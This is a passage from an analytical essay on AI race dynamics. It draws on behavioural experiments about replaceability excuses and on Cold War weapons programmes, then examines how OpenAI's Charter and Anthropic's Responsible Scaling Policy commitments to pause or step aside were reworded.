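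A developer's opposition to a rule can also mislead, because even a developer that badly wants restraint would fight a rule that binds it but leaves its main rival free. Such a rule would move it from mutual racing to a position where only the rival races, which lowers its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 0. But it would have good reason to propose a version that also covered the rival, whereas a developer in deadlock would not.

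The details of a rule can help show whether a leader that supports it wants restraint or protection from competitors. A leader that mainly wants to burden smaller competitors has little reason to back a law that exempts them, or provisions that fall hardest on the largest models, such as a power to block their release. A leader worried about the danger might object to exempting small companies that could build something dangerous, but it should accept exemptions for those that plainly can't. It should also keep supporting the rule after it loses the lead, when the rule no longer protects its position.

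## Evidence from outside AI: experiments on excuses and past weapons races

In October 2016, British members of parliament proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations of war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place, with fewer scruples. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote him in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* to illustrate the replacement argument. Nobody can rerun that decision to find out whether Johnson was right or would have wanted the sales anyway. But economists can change how replaceable people are in a laboratory and watch what they do, and historians can sometimes check in the archives what happened to a weapons programme after the official reason for it no longer held.

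### When somebody else would do it anyway

Falk and colleagues offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each if they agreed to have a healthy young mouse gassed. (The mice were laboratory surplus that would all have died otherwise, which the participants learned only afterwards.) Forty-six percent took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Fifty-nine percent took it, including at least one person in every group, so all 128 mice died.

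Someone who refuses the money in a group saves the mice only if the other seven people refuse too. A person who weighs only consequences will therefore take the €10 unless she values the mice at more than €10 divided by the chance that all seven refuse. For example, someone who values the eight mice at €40 would spare them if the decision were hers alone, but would take the money if she thought that chance was 25 percent or less. Given how people actually chose, that chance was about 0.2 percent. Participants who thought they were unlikely to make a difference were much more likely to take the money, but 18 percent of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

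In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Forty percent kept the money when deciding alone, and 58 percent did in groups, where the whole group's donation was lost if any member kept the money. When the groups played again after learning that their donation was lost, 71 percent kept the money. Repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone.

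These participants don't seem to have been making up excuses. Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders, whose only incentive was a prize for accuracy, to estimate the chance that the other seven members would all donate. The outsiders and the participants gave similar estimates, and both were far too high. So participants were, if anything, too reluctant to see themselves as replaceable, and they acted on what they believed about other people, which is model-driven reasoning. The results were still terrible by their own standards. Falk and colleagues estimate that people in the mouse experiment valued eight mice at about €71 on average, yet each group let its mice die for €10 per person. A developer can therefore be sincere about the replacement argument, and even correct, while helping to cause something that nearly everyone involved would give something up to avoid.

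People may be less likely to use the excuse when they see the act as clearly wrong. A 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that people used it when no social norm condemned the selfish act, but not when one did. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. However, *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) cites a market experiment in which people agreed with a norm against the behaviour and then ignored it.

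In Danzer and Holzmann's own survey experiment, 2,414 Germans chose between options such as a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train with much lower emissions. Some also read that the flight would take place anyway and that somebody else might take the seat. In preliminary results, statements like this led to more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing, and made people think that selfish choices were more common. If a clear norm does weaken the excuse, AI developers have little to hold them back, because there is no settled norm against training a very capable model.

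Holzmann (2026) made consumers feel replaceable and then had them vote on a rule that would bind everybody, a price on carbon dioxide emissions. Support fell by five percentage points when the revenue would go into the general state budget, but did not fall under the other two uses of the revenue. The effect is small and comes from an unrelated field, but it counts against the hope that feeling replaceable will by itself lead people to support regulation.

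### Believing the worst of others, and not looking

Critics of AI companies often make the harsher accusation that people who gain from acting selfishly convince themselves that everyone else is worse. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in Argentina in *Conveniently upset*. An "allocator" and a "seller" each started with ten tokens, and the allocator could move tokens between them. Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens, and others only two. The seller, who didn't know which limit applied, could secretly accept a side payment that cut the value of every token by two thirds. The limit therefore gave allocators no clue to whether their seller had accepted the payment. Yet 85 percent of those who could take eight tokens thought that their seller had accepted it, compared with 48 percent of those who could take two.

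When the experimenters asked what share of all sellers had accepted the payment, the powerful allocators guessed 64 percent on average and the weak ones 48 percent. The true figure was 66 percent. As Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) pointed out in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, the people with the most to gain from cynicism were nearly right, and those with little to gain were too generous. This weakens the evidence that people who can take more talk themselves into cynicism. The three researchers repeated the game in Switzerland with 106 allocators and also asked 55 neutral observers. The powerful allocators guessed 47 percent, the observers 46 and the weak allocators 33, while the true figure was 42.

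Two further replications make the effect look fragile. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, found a smaller gap in what 77 allocators in Pittsburgh believed about their own partners, and almost none in what they believed about sellers in general. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, used a larger sample and a somewhat different design and did not reproduce the main findings; if anything, beliefs leaned in the opposite direction.

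Ging-Jehli and colleagues also ran their own game, in which one player could take tokens from another before the other could take any back. Players who took everything expected that their opponent would have taken about eight tokens from them if they had taken none, while players who took less expected about four. As a group, the 80 first movers were about as accurate as neutral observers, so the simplest explanation is that some people were more afraid than others and acted on it, rather than that they invented a threat. An executive who expects the worst of rivals and races hard fits the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove bad faith.

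The evidence that people avoid inconvenient facts is much stronger. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. 27 percent took the $6. Other people saw their own payoffs but had to click a button, for free, to see the stranger's. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first group's choice, 63 percent took the $6. This comparison used only 35 people, but Ahumada and colleagues repeated it with 213, replacing the stranger with a children's hospital. Selfish choices rose from 17 percent to 55 percent when the hospital's payoff was hidden.

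So people may find it easier to avoid learning something than to believe something false. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer is fooling itself about its rivals could look at what the developer has tried to find out. For example, if it says that a competitor is a few months behind, the outsider could ask whether it has ever paid anyone to check. Ahumada and colleagues also found no link between different kinds of excuse-seeking in the same person, so catching an executive in one kind is not much reason to suspect another.

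### From participants to companies

These percentages can't simply be applied to AI companies. The participants were mostly students who made one or two anonymous choices over small sums. Unlike AI developers, they couldn't influence each other by setting an example, negotiating or lobbying for a rule. In the mouse experiment, the researchers could count the dead mice and work out exactly how replaceable each person had been, which nobody can do for OpenAI or Anthropic.

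A company's decisions also involve many people. This could make self-deception less common, since a company loses money if it misjudges its competitors, and some of its staff are paid to notice such mistakes. But it could also make things worse, as Reuben reports growing evidence that people behave more selfishly when acting together than when acting alone. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility.

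The experiments are most useful for showing how individuals can behave without lying. Government weapons programs are better evidence of what large organizations do when their reason for racing fails, and governments have left unusually good records of them.

A changed-premise test on such a programme requires that the people in charge knew their reason was false while they could still change course. The investigator also has to ask whether they had a second reason that would have been enough by itself, and whether they had it before the first one failed. The second reason deserves more trust if it was recorded in the minutes well before that failure than if it first appeared soon after.

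### The atomic bomb without a German rival

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb brought many physicists, several of them refugees, into the Manhattan Project. In late 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos captured scientific papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.

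Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He was apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its people had never worked harder to speed up the work than between the German surrender and the bomb's use.

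Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb as a young physicist, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of Germany, and that when Germany was defeated it did not occur to him to reconsider. He had stopped asking whether he should continue, which differs from rationalization and persuasion because he didn't adopt a new reason. A person can start something because of a sincere and sensible view of a rival and carry on out of habit, so a developer that fails a changed-premise test today may still have been model-driven when it began.

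The main rival explanation is the war with Japan, which was still being fought and was a serious reason to continue. As early as May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific. According to the minutes, one reason was that the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode. The committee was evidently afraid of German physicists even while it was planning to use the bomb on Japan.

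Officials also had less respectable reasons for building the bomb. In an account published some forty years later, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. That gave officials a strong motive to finish the bomb regardless of what Germany was doing.

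Not everyone who stayed on the Manhattan Project ignored the evidence. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Some of those who did know changed their position without resigning. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed physicist Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first been offered detailed public surrender terms and refused them. A researcher who stays at an AI company after the official reason for its work has weakened may likewise be trying to change what the company does.

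### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September, American intelligence estimated, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, fewer than the Americans had.

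Kennedy had asked Congress in March to speed up the Polaris submarine missiles and double production capacity for the silo-based Minuteman missiles. The build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. The justification changed. In 1962 McNamara spoke of being able to destroy Soviet military forces while sparing cities, and later he emphasized the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society after absorbing an attack.

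David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) describes a meeting at which White House aides argued that 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 McNamara wanted. McNamara agreed, but when Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, he said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The military chiefs were asking for 3,000. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) also attributes much of the missile force's final size to bargaining among the administration, the armed services and Congress.

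McNamara gave a more flattering explanation in a speech in September 1967. In 1961, he said, the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many more, and the United States had to insure itself against that. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed such a large arsenal. A missile takes years to build, so a government can reasonably respond to what a rival might have later. An AI developer whose competitor turns out to be behind could make the same defence. But a force built as insurance should shrink as the risk falls, and the planned force shrank far less than the estimate of Soviet missiles did. The lower estimate did have some effect, since McNamara held the total well below what the chiefs wanted, but Halberstam's story suggests that by then Congress constrained him more than the Soviet threat did.

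### Sentinel and the Chinese threat

McNamara spent most of his 1967 speech arguing against building defences against Soviet missiles. He said the Soviets would build more missiles to overwhelm them, and both sides would be worse off. He then announced that the United States would build a light missile defence, called Sentinel, to stop the small number of missiles that China might have in the 1970s. He said there were "marginal grounds" for it.

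Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, studied the decision to deploy anti-ballistic missiles in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). He found that President Johnson was caught between McNamara, who opposed a large system, and the military chiefs and senior senators, who wanted one against the Soviets. Johnson also had reason to fear that, before the 1968 election, Republicans would accuse him of allowing a new gap. The participants could agree to announce China as the reason for a small system, because McNamara could then say that it was not the start of a race with the Soviets, while the chiefs could support it as the first stage of a bigger one.

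The premise was less clearly wrong than in the other two cases. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, so the danger had some basis, but its long-range missiles arrived much later than American officials expected, and the first full-range test came only in 1980. The policy changed well before then. In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard, kept much the same missiles and radars, and made its main purpose protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack. In 1972 he signed a treaty with the Soviets that limited each country to two defensive sites, which ended any prospect of defending the whole United States against China.

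In 1969 Nixon kept the equipment but changed the main reason for it, and in 1972 he gave up most of the system in return for an agreement with the Soviets that did not include China. Both changes suggest that the Soviet Union had mattered more than China all along. But Nixon may have judged the Chinese threat differently from his predecessor, especially after visiting Beijing a few months before he signed the treaty. Halperin was also using the case to argue that bureaucratic politics shapes foreign policy, and someone studying China's weapons might have given the June test more weight.

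Historians have had good reason to write about these programmes because they continued after their official reasons weakened, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often governments ignore a failed premise. In his March 1961 message to Congress, Kennedy also cancelled a nuclear-powered bomber that few people now remember. Press reports in 1958 that the Soviets were already flying one had not been borne out, although the reasons Kennedy gave were the cost and the remote prospect of a useful aircraft.

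### When every argument points the same way

Outsiders often have to judge an argument before its premises can fail, so it would help to recognize rationalization from the arguments themselves. *Understanding Beliefs* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, suggests a way to do this. Supporters of a policy often believe that every consideration favours it, even when the considerations are logically unconnected. For example, people who thought Saddam Hussein was a grave threat also tended to think that the Iraq war would be cheap and that democracy would follow. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. In an earlier book, Jervis noticed the same pattern in arguments over banning nuclear tests, where people's views about the health effects of fallout went along with their views about whether testing produced better weapons.

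If five unrelated questions each had an even chance of favouring a policy, the chance that all five would favour it is 1 in 32. Someone who concludes that racing is best for safety, democracy, medicine, national security and shareholders should at least question how they reached all five conclusions.

However, sensible people are most likely to adopt policies that have everything in their favour, so supporters of adopted policies will see such agreement more often than once in 32 times. The considerations may also be less independent than they look. For example, a large technical lead could improve a developer's finances and give it time for safety work. People also tend to leave out drawbacks in public, even if they weighed them carefully in private. And someone may choose a policy for one good reason and add four bad ones afterwards, in which case the agreement is suspicious but the original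 reason was real.

Jervis's sign also appears on both sides of an argument, so it can't show which side is right. Critics who believe that the race is imaginary, that slowing down would be easy and that it would have no drawbacks show the sign too. Amodei does better than many people by this standard, because he admits that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. That counts slightly in favour of his reasoning, and would count for more if Anthropic had ever given up something it wanted because of that drawback.

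The historian Bruce Kuklick studied the intellectuals who advised American governments from the late 1940s to the Vietnam War. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he made the broader argument that their theories seldom determined policy. Politicians chose for political reasons, and the strategists mostly supplied a respectable rationale afterwards. The missile build-up fits this well, since the official doctrine changed more than once while the plans for a large force survived. If Kuklick is right, an AI company's investors and competitors are a better guide to what it will do than its essays about the race.

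Even in Kuklick's period, research sometimes changed policy. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, showed that American bombers at overseas bases were vulnerable to a surprise attack, and the Air Force changed its basing plans. A rationale can also constrain the people who use it. Once McNamara had said that Sentinel was meant to defend against Chinese missiles, he could defend a light system but not a heavy one.

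The comparison with the heads of AI companies is also weaker because most of the advisers Kuklick describes had theories but little power, so officials could take what was useful and ignore the rest. Amodei both writes the theory and runs the company. He has to keep his investors, but he doesn't need to persuade a president to follow his reasoning about rivals, and he is better placed than anyone else at the company to make the theory fit a decision he has already made.

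## Written promises and how their wording changed

A written promise records what a company said it would do before it knew how hard the promise would be to keep. If the company later changes the wording, the old text and the date of the change remain on record, so outsiders can compare the company's stated reason with what else was happening at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both described, years in advance, circumstances in which they would stop. In 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out its promise, and Anthropic rewrote most of its promise.

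### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

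In March 2026 the blogger skandium argued in *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* that OpenAI should now honour this promise and surrender the race to Anthropic. In skandium's view, Anthropic's safety culture and its method of training models on written principles made it the kind of project OpenAI had described. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI could use almost every condition in the promise to avoid keeping it.

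OpenAI never defined "value-aligned", but the obvious meaning is that the other project shares OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Anthropic professes a similar aim, and Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI when it published the Charter. But the two companies had just disagreed about a question of values. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that the companies' values differ, although Anthropic had taken the more cautious position.

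OpenAI would find it harder to deny that Anthropic was safety-conscious, because a project doesn't have to be safer than OpenAI to qualify. Anthropic had made the denial slightly easier that February by dropping its own promise to pause.

Whether Anthropic was close to building AGI depends on whose forecast one believes. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI accepted that forecast and expected Anthropic to succeed, then its example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, had been met. However, the other project also has to get close "before we do", and OpenAI could reply that it was at least as close. The example trigger doesn't show which company is closer, since several could meet it at the same time.

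Stepping aside would also achieve less in a race among many companies than it would have in a race between two. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at its maximum and μ at 1, removing one of two teams eliminates the risk because the remaining team has nobody to beat. Removing one of five teams lowers the risk only from 80 percent to 75 percent.

OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a project met the conditions, so in practice it would be the judge. It handled a similar question more carefully when money depended on the answer. Under its contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement that it had. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracked the provision's wording over the years, noted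 that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026 (Willison, 2026). The Charter has never had such a panel, so nobody outside OpenAI can establish that the promise to step aside applies.

### What the April 2026 principles changed

When OpenAI published its new principles in April 2026, Desmarais reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift, from the long-term risks of AGI toward how AI is already changing society and who holds power over it. The new principles contain no promise to stop and assist anyone. However, OpenAI's Charter page still carried that clause on August 16, 2026, its wording unchanged since before the principles came out. Accounts that describe the clause as deleted are therefore wrong, at least formally.

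The promise had also been at risk earlier, when OpenAI planned to restructure itself. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed those plans, compares what OpenAI's nonprofit stood to lose under successive proposals. Under an earlier proposal, the promise would have been lost by default, but the final arrangement in 2025 kept it along with the rest of the Charter.

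Even so, OpenAI now seems to work from the principles. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guide its work and linked to the April document. OpenAI therefore has a current statement without the promise and an older one with it, and outsiders cannot know which it would follow. In April investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, on par with OpenAI, so keeping the promise would have meant asking OpenAI's investors to help an equally valued competitor win.

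OpenAI has a reason for the change other than money. In the principles, it promises to resist the concentration of AI in a few hands, and it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If they are right, handing the lead to one rival could be dangerous, however careful the rival was. In 2018 OpenAI had treated competition late in the race mainly as a danger. Its change of view may be sincere, but it also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

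### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more detailed. Its first responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, explain that Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

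Anthropic removed that language on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put this more bluntly to *TIME* when he spoke of competitors blazing ahead.

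The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The old policy's plans for more capable models included security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing them, but the new policy only recommends such security to the industry. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's fear of China. However, Anthropic has promised research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security, and Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the highest standard isn't yet possible.

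Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

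If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A developer in an assurance game would hold back on roughly these terms, but it would rarely find that they applied. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models, and strong evidence means being 90 percent sure that all four models are safe. If the safety of each model is independent of the others, Anthropic would have to be about 97 percent sure of each one. The commitments also don't oblige Anthropic to delay in the situation it says it fears, in which several companies are close together and some are careless.

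Anthropic's remaining promises would fit well with OpenAI's. If Anthropic got clearly ahead and close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and help, and Anthropic would use its lead to make sure the technology was safe. This would work only if Google and the Chinese companies were far enough behind, and if OpenAI agreed that Anthropic was ahead.

Both of Anthropic's commitments also depend on what counts as highly capable. In February 2026 the phrase meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at either models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the speed of progress for reasons that plausibly included automation. Anthropic added that it would not count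 the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. This is a defensible way to identify runaway progress, but AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before either commitment to delay applied.

### A requirement to write the race argument down

Version 3.0 added a reporting requirement that outsiders may find more useful than the old promise. Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it concludes that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain this in the report. The explanation must cover how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its judgment, the expected benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.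 If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

This is close to the record economists would want, because it shows what the company believed about its rivals when it made the decision. If Anthropic wrote that a competitor was three months behind and the competitor turned out to be a year behind, outsiders could see whether Anthropic slowed down. But Anthropic can remove sensitive passages from the public version, and it requires an outside review only when the models are highly capable and the redactions are significant.

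Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of these goals on October 6, nearly three months early. The goal was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as everyone in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself that it had succeeded, but the goal was specific enough that it could have failed.

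Anthropic clarified in its policy in April 2026 that it may pause even when it has no obligation to. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported such a voluntary delay in November. But a company can be careful without a policy that permits it. The old promise was valuable because it restricted what Anthropic could do later, when being careful might be expensive.

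### Whether the old promise was unconditional

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, and some say its employees repeatedly told them that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. Karnofsky (2026), whose wife is Anthropic's president, disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic would be unable to back out, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

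The history of the exceptions only partly supports him. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with a better model and looser safeguards would not have qualified. The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to act.

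Karnofsky's "always" is too strong. The 2023 promise was close to unconditional where ordinary competition was concerned, but by late 2024 a footnote had made it conditional. People who had read only that the policy was a public commitment had good reason to misunderstand it. The company also had a commercial reason not to correct them, since the stronger reading impressed recruits and customers.

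The 2026 version reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. If it learns nothing about its competitors, it can now go without the strong safeguards it would have kept under the old rule. This matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

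Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because they value the risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals. They also prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. However, they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent. A safety company that stopped work because its models were too dangerous would get governments' attention, but one that released a model after publishing a report admitting that the risk was unacceptable probably would not. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and that it could have made promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

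The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the new policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He also objected that a separate document, written to comply with new laws, had no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules that will soon be out of date, but it is a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, because that promise was supposed to limit the company's flexibility.

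### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tied some of its safeguards to those of other developers before Anthropic did. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind adopted them might therefore depend on whether others did. In April 2025, OpenAI added a different clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, under which it could relax its requirements if another developer built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

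| Policy | What rivals would have to do | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar safeguards | Not adopt them either |
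| OpenAI, April 2025 | Build or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Go without the industry-wide safeguards, unless it has a clear lead or all close rivals are safe |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check. Before using it, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, so outsiders could ask whether the rival had behaved as OpenAI claimed. Google DeepMind does not have to make such an announcement, so it could leave out a safeguard without anyone learning that competition was the reason. In July 2025 OpenAI for the first time treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as potentially dangerous in biology. Although it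 had an excuse to use the clause, it added stronger safeguards instead.

The condition about overall risk may be less protective than it sounds. It turns the replacement argument into a rule, with the same weakness as in the experiment with the mice, where nearly everybody could correctly say that their own choice made little difference. If one careless company has already released a dangerous model, each of the others might conclude that lowering its own safeguards would add very little to the risk, even though together they could add a lot. Requiring a company to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because it can be slightly more careful than a reckless competitor and still be reckless.

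Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. By then, eleven companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them when writing laws. If the race to the top works because companies copy each other, they can also copy a weaker standard. However, Google DeepMind had made this particular change a year before Anthropic did.

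### What companies did about their promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, report what the models could do, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal a trained model. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose rivals were ahead could have released new models that the promises didn't cover. For the companies that joined that September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

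In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in material the companies had published, partly using an AI search tool. A company scored a point when its own documents showed that the answer was yes.

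OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3 percent). The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The weakest area by far was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

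A zero meant only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and one with excellent security might have good reason not to describe it. Some low scorers, such as Palantir, did not mainly build models and had few weights to protect. A developer that raced mainly because it feared China should have protected its weights particularly well, but the result is much better evidence of how little the companies had told the public than of whether they feared theft.

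The high scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed their behaviour, since many might have tested their models and offered rewards for finding bugs anyway. OpenAI's score shows that it documented its safety work better than most companies. None of the 30 questions was about giving up a release or letting a competitor get ahead, so the study can't show whether any company would keep a promise that required either.

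### What was happening when the wording changed

Anthropic has relaxed its policy several times without mentioning rivals. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of safety tests three days late during the policy's first year. It then extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. On May 14, 2025, it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

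These changes count against the idea that Anthropic blames its competitors whenever it wants to relax a rule. But they also show that it sometimes relaxes a rule just as the rule becomes inconvenient, even without pressure from competitors. So it might have made the much larger revision of February 2026 without that pressure too.

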